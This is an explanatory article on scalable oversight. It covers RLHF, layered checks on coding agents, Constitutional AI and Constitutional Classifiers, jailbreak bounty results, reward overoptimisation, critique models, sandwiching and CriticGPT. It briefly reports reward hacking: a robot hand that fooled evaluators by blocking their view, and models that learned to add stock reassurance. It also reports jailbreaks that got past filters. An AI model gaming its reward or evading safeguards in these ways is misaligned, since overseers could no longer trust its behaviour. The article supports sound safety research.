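# Layered AI assistants and automated checks for turning limited human feedback into constraints on agents

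## Why human feedback runs short and what a stack of checks is

A coding agent is a language model that can open and edit files, run commands and tests, and read the results, working until it finishes the job or stops to ask a question. On a long job it may take 10,000 actions, while the person who set the task has time to read a few dozen. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people cannot fully judge unaided, usually with the help of other AI. For the coding agent, the problem is how to use a few dozen human judgements to govern all the actions that nobody reads.

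A user who reads only a random sample will probably miss rare harmful actions. If 20 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and the user reads 40 picked at random, the chance of finding even one harmful action is about 8%. Any the user does find will already have happened.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly by the fact that human oversight comes far less often than the system's actions, and warns that errors can compound between human checkpoints. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses logs from late 2025 and early 2026 to show how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with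 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped supervising. But an interruption only helps if the user is watching at the right moment. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a run of 10,000 actions is still an extreme case.

### Training from human feedback

The established way to get more use from a small amount of human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the modern version using simulated robots and Atari games (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017).

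It begins with comparisons. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum of those numbers is the clip's score R. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

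Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the agent towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly, and the person sees almost none of this stage.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

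The same experiments also showed that a few early judgements can fail to cover what an agent does later. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only from a beginner's play, so its scores became a poor guide to what people wanted as the agent changed and reached new situations. People had to keep giving feedback during training.

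Developers of language models follow the same procedure with pairs of written answers in place of clips.

### Too little time, and too little ability

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why human evaluation falls short. People make simple mistakes because their time, attention and care are limited. They also misjudge hard tasks even when they have plenty of time. The survey treats the first problem as tractable within RLHF and the second as fundamental.

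Code review shows clearly how human time runs short. In most software teams, a colleague reads each proposed change, known as a pull request, before it enters the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. After ten months the company was close to its target and was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review now covered more pull requests than human review did, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment. Reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is evidence against a collapse in quality, although both measures count only the faults that somebody noticed.

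Human review is also scarce in public code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them. People took part in the recorded review of about 16%. The share that people actually reviewed is probably higher, since a maintainer can read a change without recording a review.

More reviewers would ease that shortage, but they would help much less when people lack the ability to judge the work. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also describe a simulated robotic hand that human evaluators trained to grasp an object while watching it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the object and the evaluators' viewpoint, which looked to them like progress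 towards a grasp.

The two shortages call for different remedies. If people judge well but slowly, a model that imitates their judgement is useful. If they judge badly, the model copies their mistakes, and reinforcement learning then rewards the agent for whatever those mistakes let through. In that case a helper has to do better than the unaided person, which is much harder to show.

### The parts of a stack

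A stack is a set of models and fixed checks that uses scarce human judgement to constrain an agent's behaviour. The human input may be written rules, labelled examples, a list of permitted commands or a decision on a single hard case. A learned check is a model that judges an output or an action, and it can err on any input. A fixed check is a rule that ordinary software enforces, such as a test, a type check (which rejects code that mixes incompatible kinds of data) or a sandbox (which limits the files, networks and commands an agent can use). Escalation means passing a case to a person.

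Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder. The sandbox blocks the command if the folder is outside the project. If the folder is inside, a permission list determines whether deletion needs further approval, and a learned check compares the command with what the user asked for. If the learned check is inconclusive, the system asks the user. Both the rules and the user's answer reflect the user's judgement, and the rules also apply to thousands of commands that the user never sees.

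The phrase "layered AI assistants and automated checks" comes from *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025). Vibe coding is software development in which people judge AI-written code by what it does when they run it, without reading it line by line. The survey proposes these layers with the aim of generalising even limited feedback into reliable constraints on agents, but does not present this as a result. The proposal appears in a chapter on future impact and open challenges, which also says that integrated security frameworks for vibe coding remain a major challenge to build.

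*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025), which the survey cites for the idea, models a process in which trusted models oversee stronger ones, which then become the trusted models for the next step. It measures capability in Elo points, the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. At a gap of that size, the estimated success rate of oversight ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across four games, and it fell further for stronger systems. These figures are extrapolated from games, so they do not give the failure rate of any deployed stack, but they do show that adding levels of oversight does not by itself make the result reliable.

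In the survey, "constraints" covers both dispositions an agent learns in training and limits enforced from outside while it runs. Training can, for instance, dispose an agent to ask before it deletes anything. The agent carries that disposition into every later job, including jobs nobody foresaw, but nothing outside the agent enforces it. It may fail in unfamiliar circumstances or under a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads and meant to divert it from the user's task. A sandbox can block access to a folder however the agent was trained, but it doesn't prevent a ruinous edit to a file the agent is allowed to change.

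A learned check can be a reward model, which shapes the agent during training and may play no part afterwards, or a monitor or approver, which examines the agent's actions while it works. Software can make each action wait for the check's verdict. The wait is enforced as reliably as the software works, but the verdict is a model's judgement and may be wrong. Anthropic accordingly treats training an agent to stop when it is uncertain as a complement to permission systems and human oversight.

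### Whether judging is easier than producing

Most stacks assume that evaluating an AI system's work should be easier than generating it, a premise that Jan Leike, a former co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, sets out in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If so, a person can supervise work that they could not have done themselves. An AI assistant can make the evaluation easier still, and evaluating the assistant should be easier than doing the assistant's job. The best-known proposals build on this premise in different ways. According to BlueDot, which runs a course on AI alignment, recursive reward modelling uses AI to help people judge other AI, amplification breaks a task into simpler parts, and debate has models argue before a human judge.

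Checking a mathematical proof is plausibly easier than finding one. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but a reader can check each line by confirming that it follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule. If the proof is written in a formal language, a small program can check every line. The whole proof is valid if each step is, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted.

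A large design lacks this structure. A payment system with 50 components, for example, has 1,225 pairs of components. Two of them may each be built on the assumption that the other confirms that a customer owns an account, so neither does. Each looks correct when a reviewer inspects it alone. To declare the design sound, the reviewer has to rule out such flaws in every combination of components, including combinations of three or more. Producing a plausible design with one subtle flaw may well take less work than showing that a design has none.

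Help from another model could narrow the gap, because a bug may be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. Leike describes a test of this at OpenAI, in which people judged model-written solutions to coding tasks without running the code. Those who had help from a critic model were more accurate on average, but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the result as inconclusive. Even a good critic helps only with the flaws it raises, and if it raises none, the reviewer still has to search the whole design.

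### Two error rates and three strengths of assurance

A check can fail by letting something harmful through or by stopping something harmless. The counts below are invented and use the earlier example of an agent that takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful.

| | Check stops the action | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
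| Total | 515 | 9,485 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the check lets through, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the check stops, here 499 out of 9,980, or 5%.

Because harmful actions are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate means that only about 3% of the stopped actions are harmful. If every stopped action goes to the user, the user has 515 decisions to make. That many decisions can use up the attention the check was meant to save and lead to approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without scrutiny. To keep the total at 40 while still catching the same 16 harmful actions, the check could raise only 24 false alarms, a rate of about 0.24%.

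How much we can trust such rates depends on how they were obtained. The strongest assurance is a proof under stated assumptions. An engineer might prove that no program inside a sandbox can write outside one folder, provided that the operating system behaves as specified and the configuration is correct. This guarantee covers every action, including those nobody has thought of, but only while the assumptions hold. It is also limited to the property proved, so a proof about folders does not show whether an edit serves the user. Ge and colleagues note that lightweight proofs of functional correctness already work on some AI-generated modules, though their scalability is still limited.

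A statistical bound on a known distribution is weaker. Suppose reviewers draw 300 actions at random from those a check has let through, judge each one correctly and find none harmful. They can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the actions it lets through are harmful. The bound holds for future actions only if they come from the same distribution. Further training can change the distribution, as it did for the Pong agent, and an attacker can change it by looking for inputs on which the check fails.

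A measured rate on a test set is weaker still, because it covers only the cases in that set. If a check misses 4 harmful actions out of 20, its measured miss rate is 20%. Even if those 20 were a random draw from real use, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 44%. Often they are not a random draw, because real failures are rare or hard to recognise, so researchers plant flaws in otherwise ordinary outputs. Leike favours such tests for tasks where nobody has the correct answers, but warns in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the choice of flaws matters a great deal and that natural ones are difficult to make. A check that catches most planted bugs may do much worse on the mistakes that agents make on their own.

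## Turning a few human rules and answers into many labels

A reward model extends human judgement by learning from examples, each of which a person has to judge. People can also give input that applies more widely than a choice between two outputs. They can write a rule for a model to apply to cases they never see, identify a wrong answer when they don't know the right one, or answer a small question about what they want before an agent starts work.

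### Written principles in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels marking answers as harmful. They instead wrote 16 short principles for criticising answers and 16 for comparing them. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

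They started with a model that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful but had no training in refusing harmful requests. They gave it a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour and recorded the answer. Then they showed the model a randomly chosen principle and asked it to criticise and rewrite its answer. In one example, the model first offers help with getting into a neighbour's wifi, then notes that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and finally advises against it.

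The researchers collected four such rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model generated the rest. They then trained a fresh language model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers that kept it useful.

The next stage works like RLHF, but a model replaces the human labeller. The newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model reads both answers and a randomly chosen principle, then answers a multiple-choice question about which is less harmful. The reward model is trained on the feedback model's probabilities, so if the feedback model puts 70% on answer A and 30% on answer B, the reward model learns to predict that split. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful answer. They trained one reward model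 on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning. AI labels therefore replaced human ones only for harm, and human labels had also shaped the model at the start of the process.

Crowdworkers chatted with the finished models and compared their replies. At a given level of helpfulness, they rated these models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. Part of that advantage may come from a change in instructions. These crowdworkers were told to prefer replies that explained the objection over replies that dodged the subject, whereas the workers who labelled the older models' training data had probably rewarded dodging.

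The written criticisms also mattered less than you would expect from the procedure. They were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the criticism and asking directly for a rewrite made no noticeable difference. A sensible criticism next to an improved answer therefore doesn't show that the criticism caused the improvement.

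A principle about what a wise person would say leaves almost all the interpretation to the feedback model. The labels therefore combine a little human judgement with a great deal that the model learned from its training text, and if the model consistently misreads a principle, it repeats the same error in thousands of labels. More detailed rules leave less to interpretation. The 2026 revision of Claude's constitution has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026). That paper's pipeline uses Claude Opus 5 to write, rewrite and score training text based on the constitution.

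### Rules that train a filter

Constitutional AI changes the model's own behavior. Anthropic later used written rules to build separate filters that monitor a model's conversations and block dangerous content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed these filters to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single methods that draw detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

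The rules describe both permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions in every category and then answers them. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples, add known attack styles and remove accidental refusals. The pipeline produces each example for a known category, so nobody has to label the results by hand.

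Two language models learn from this material. One screens the user's prompt. The other estimates, after each token the main model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software cuts the answer off.

The permitted categories are meant to stop the filter from blocking every question that mentions chemistry, which can take a lot of data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is an open-weights filter that also learns from examples generated from a constitution. Of its 1.26 million examples, 47.9% are harmless but close to a forbidden category, 35.0% are harmful, and the rest are ordinary requests.

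Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One apparent success resulted from a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had correctly flagged the answer.

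The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built an improved version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of attempts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals in real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. Running the filters increased computing costs by 23.7%.

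A miss rate of 4.4% on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration in which participants tried to get past its filters on eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Unlike a real attacker, the participants had an automatic grader that quickly told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and they faced filters that Anthropic left unchanged all week.

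Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the earlier pair of filters with one that checks the question and answer together, because the old output filter checked only the answer and could miss harm that was apparent only next to the question. This increased the computation needed for filtering by about 50%. To reduce it, they added a smaller first filter that checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one. A false alarm from the first filter now only triggers a second check, so the first filter can flag generously. In the final version, the first filter is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while it writes. The second stage combines the probe with a separate filter.

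Human attackers searched each design for serious flaws. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious flaws found | Test queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
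| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe plus filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are tiny. If we treat each query as an independent attempt, one flaw in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the first design's rate of 0.019. Finding a universal jailbreak also depends on who is searching. The paid testers found none for the design with a small and a larger filter, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final version without finding one.

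The savings are easier to establish. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% more computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, measured over a month of traffic. These filters judge a model's text, but developers can also have a model check an agent's actions against a written policy, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's auto mode.

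### Ruling out one wrong answer

Rules help little when a question needs several kinds of expertise and nobody has them all. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from judgements that only rule answers out.

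Suppose each question has K possible answers, one of them correct, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one wrong answer. Because the organisers pick the specialist at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

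Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be the share of these exclusions in which the model had picked the excluded answer. When the model is right, it never picks an excluded answer. When it is wrong, which happens a share 1 − A of the time, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that the specialist excluded that very one is 1/(K − 1). So

q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and therefore

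A = 1 − (K − 1)q

If a model picks the excluded answer on 10% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. This estimate doesn't require knowing the correct answer to any of the questions.

An exclusion carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. The number rises with more options and lower accuracy, from about 3.9 at four options and 70% accuracy to 71 at 16 options and 20% accuracy.

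The random procedure also yields some full answers, and combining them with the exclusions gives a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy. If 1,200 four-option questions go to random specialists, about 300 will produce a yes (a full answer) and 900 a no (an exclusion). For a model that is right 70% of the time, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 2.6 percentage points from the full answers alone and 3.0 from the exclusions alone. Combining the two estimates, weighted by their precision, reduces the standard error to about 2.0.

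The estimate depends heavily on the random draw. Suppose the same model, right 70% of the time, makes all its mistakes by picking the most tempting wrong answer, and experts choose for themselves which answer to exclude. If they always exclude the tempting one, q is 30% and the formula gives an accuracy of 10%. If they always exclude an absurd answer that the model never picks, q is zero and the formula gives 100%. Collecting more labels would not correct either figure.

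Experts' mistakes also distort the accuracy estimate. If 5% of the exclusions wrongly rule out the correct answer, a model with 70% accuracy will appear to have about 61%, assuming that the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Specialists in neighbouring fields may also disagree about where a case belongs. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling biased and noisy exclusions but leave applying them here to future work.

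Their experiments confirm the statistics but don't test real experts, because they generated the exclusions from answer keys. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the model's accuracy over the full set was 78.0%. Estimates from three runs with 300 exclusions each averaged 77.0%, but their standard deviation was 12.5 points, so any one of them could have been far off. Combining full answers with more exclusions gave an estimate of 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. On a Japanese financial test with 16 industries, where the model was right about a fifth of the time, exclusions alone performed badly, as the formula predicts.

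Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide two programs that automatically search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. They tried both the raw and the corrected score as the guide and reported whichever did better, so the margin may be somewhat overstated.

The approach needs a fixed list of possible answers. Debugging sometimes provides one, such as the components of a large service that has failed, and the engineers responsible for each component may be able to say the fault isn't theirs. A request to build a new website has no such list, and the person asking may not yet have decided what they want.

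### Splitting a request into small decisions

Someone who asks a coding agent for a recipe-sharing site leaves hundreds of choices open, many of which they would struggle to describe. If they wait until the site exists to give feedback, they have a lot to inspect, and every correction takes extra work. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, collect human input before the agent writes any code.

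Their system divides the request into a tree of topics. The main branches cover the product overview, core functions, performance and security requirements, business rules and user experience, and each divides into narrower topics. The system takes the topics one at a time and asks questions the user can answer by choosing or ranking options. For a university website, it might ask whether to organise pages by type of visitor or type of information. The user can also reply that they don't care or don't know.

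After each topic, the system summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them, so an early answer can remove later questions or add new ones. When no topics remain, it writes a requirements document for a coding agent to follow. A few dozen choices can then produce a specification that the user could not have written without help.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues needed to know what a user wanted, so they had a language model write a requirements document for each of 37 real websites. Each document served as the user's hidden intention. Another model played a non-expert user who knew that intention but opened with only a vague request. A third model scored the final document by the share of hidden requirements it satisfied.

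| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary dialogue | Question tree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline improvement of 54% compares the question tree with ordinary dialogue on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest baseline in the table. The gain over Claude Code, which asked no questions, was about 3.5%. The result for GPT-5 looks more reliable, although the ordinary-dialogue score of 0.503 may be too low, since the scores for the five parts of those documents average 0.57.

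The simulated user is a larger worry. On 272 test questions, it matched the answers of human annotators 68% of the time, close to the 72% at which the annotators matched each other. But it could consult a complete specification, which a real person with a vague idea doesn't have. The experiment shows that the questions can extract an intention that already exists in detail. It is much weaker evidence about people who form their preferences as they go, and who may accept whatever options the system offers. The only real user in the study was a non-expert who worked through ten cases, and scores rose with the number of questions answered.

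Zhou and colleagues then trained the model that asks the questions, using the simulated user's reactions as the reward. The model lost points each time the user answered that they didn't care. With GPT-5 writing the documents, this training raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.629, and adding rewards from an expert evaluator raised it to 0.659.

Training covered only the first two branches of the tree. When the researchers used the training set-up to test the model trained on reactions alone, its scores rose on those two branches but fell on two of the other three. A model can avoid indifferent answers by asking better questions or by skipping dull but necessary topics such as backups, and this reward does not distinguish between the two.

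### When a model trains hard against a learned score

Reinforcement learning also reinforces errors in a learned score, as Bai and colleagues found in Constitutional AI. Models they trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. The reward model had presumably learned to associate reassurance with harmless answers, so training pushed the assistant to reassure users indiscriminately.

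Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is the main objection to extending human judgement through learned scores, because the harder developers optimise against a score, the less they can trust it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of true human preferences. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised language models against those smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising.

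To measure how far optimisation had moved a model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers the trained model gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. If every answer it gives is now 20 times as likely as before, the KL divergence is about 3. With d as the square root of that number, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed

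R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. The first term is the early improvement, and the second is the damage from following the reward model's errors. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at e times that distance. In terms of KL divergence, the formula implies that a model trained about 7.4 times past the best stopping point has lost everything it gained.

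Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern with this approach, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length, an obvious feature for a model to exploit, did not remove the pattern and may have made it worse.

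It is natural to hope that cheap AI labels will solve the problem by sheer quantity. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that quantity helps only slowly. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and developers cap the KL divergence at D, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, D)

The smaller of D and log M sets the limit. If D is smaller, developers could gain by letting the model move further. If log M is smaller, the model can learn no more from the comparisons, and extra optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

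The logarithm appears because training resembles picking the best answer from a large random collection. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of a million random draws from a bell curve is only modestly better than the best of a thousand. Under this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the limit by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, much smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

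Developers can respond to the objection by collecting fresh labels during training, as Christiano and colleagues had to do for their Pong agent, so that the reward model is trained on the behaviour it now encourages. Aouad and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the comparisons were chosen in advance. Fresh labels are probably the most direct remedy, but they take up the human time that the arrangement was meant to save. If the fault lies in written rules, fixing it takes less work, since a team can amend a category and generate new examples.

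They can also train an ensemble of reward models and distrust high scores that the models disagree on. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which robust ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scoring reduced the damage. Bai and colleagues did something similar by using all 16 comparison principles, which made the reward model noticeably more robust than using a single principle did.

The simplest response is to optimise less. Capping the KL divergence is now standard practice, but it gives up some improvement, and choosing a good cap requires an independent measure of true quality. Penalising divergence doesn't remove the need for that measure. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty raised the training score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Developers can also keep a separate checker out of training, so that the model never learns to satisfy it.

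Ensembles and caps work best against errors that vary between reward models or appear only under heavy optimisation. They do little about an error that all the labels share. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the noise is independent across comparisons, so it averages out as comparisons accumulate. But if a feedback model consistently mistakes reassurance for harmlessness, collecting more of its labels won't correct the error. Correcting it takes a person who notices the pattern or a check that draws on different evidence.

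## Models that point out flaws to a human reviewer

People can correct only the errors they notice. A model can help by writing critiques, which describe what is wrong with an output, for a person to accept or reject. OpenAI researchers tested this on short summaries in 2022, and by December 2025 a model was reviewing every pull request inside the company.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. A single model learned both tasks by imitating human examples. In one example, a summary says that a story about a hard-working king is set in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game, because the passage calls the king "Minecraft Steve".

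To see whether the critiques helped, the researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model. Those with critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. When the model had written the summary, people found at least one flaw in 78% of cases with critiques and 54% without.

A longer list of critiques isn't necessarily better, because people may accept critiques that sound right but aren't. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, then checked whether others found it. People shown critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people who weren't. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques written with assistance valid, compared with 73% of those written without it, so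 the extra critiques were about as likely to be right as the ones people wrote alone.

Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws, and the largest increase was in the number of minor flaws they found. The summaries were fairly easy to check, taking people ten minutes at most. Saunders and colleagues caution that the gains might not carry over to tasks that are hard for people to judge, where they most need help.

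### Detecting a flaw without stating it

Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to estimate the probability that a summary has any flaw, which let them compare what it could detect with what it could explain. They drew two summaries from the model and chose between them using either its probability estimates or people's judgments of how serious the flaws in its critiques were. If choosing by probability gives better summaries than choosing by critique, the model has detected problems that its critiques leave out.

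Choosing summaries by the probabilities gave better ones than choosing by the critiques, and the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones. The gap was similar on a logic puzzle, but the critiques worked better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

A wide gap may come from a vague clue, such as the writing style of someone whose summaries are often poor, so it doesn't prove that the model found a specific flaw and didn't report it.

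### Testing help against a known answer

A planted flaw gives researchers one error to look for. To score a person's whole judgement, researchers need a task with a known answer that the person can't reliably work out alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test, called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before.

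In a sandwiching test, experts can do the task, but neither non-experts nor the model can do it reliably on their own. The non-experts work with the model and may not consult experts or anything experts have written. The experts only score the result at the end. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors would then grade the advice. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in when supervising a model more capable than any expert, except that here the experts can catch their mistakes.

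Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, so an answer key could replace the experts. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. Some answered exam questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from school subjects to professional ones. Others answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words. These stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes.

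| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored much higher than the model did alone and than they did without it. On the exam questions, some participants asked the model about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between, so that one answer couldn't influence the next. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up. The model did not make these checks on its own, which helps explain why people working with it did better.

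The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. Each task originally had a fifth participant, but Bowman and colleagues removed one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%). Removing them fits the design, which called for non-experts, but it also excluded the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor would not. They probably learned little from this, since their accuracy barely changed between the first and second halves of the work.

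Participants were also often wrong when they were most confident. On MMLU, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions but was right on only 81% of them. These questions accounted for about 16 of the group's 22 errors, so someone who double-checked only the less confident answers would have missed most of the mistakes.

### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

OpenAI then moved from summaries to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to comment on specific passages of a program.

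To produce most of the critic's training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They could easily tell which critiques had caught the bug because they had planted it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

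In one example, ChatGPT's code is supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checks whether the file's location begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT points out that an attacker could get around this check with a similarly named folder or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). For example, the code would open "/safedir-old/passwords.txt". The specific replacement that CriticGPT suggests would stop the similar-name attack but not the link, because it also compares only the text of the two locations. CriticGPT's other comments on the same code exaggerate lesser issues, such as the function opening files only for reading.

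The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' shorter critiques and, to a lesser extent, to gaps in their specialist knowledge.

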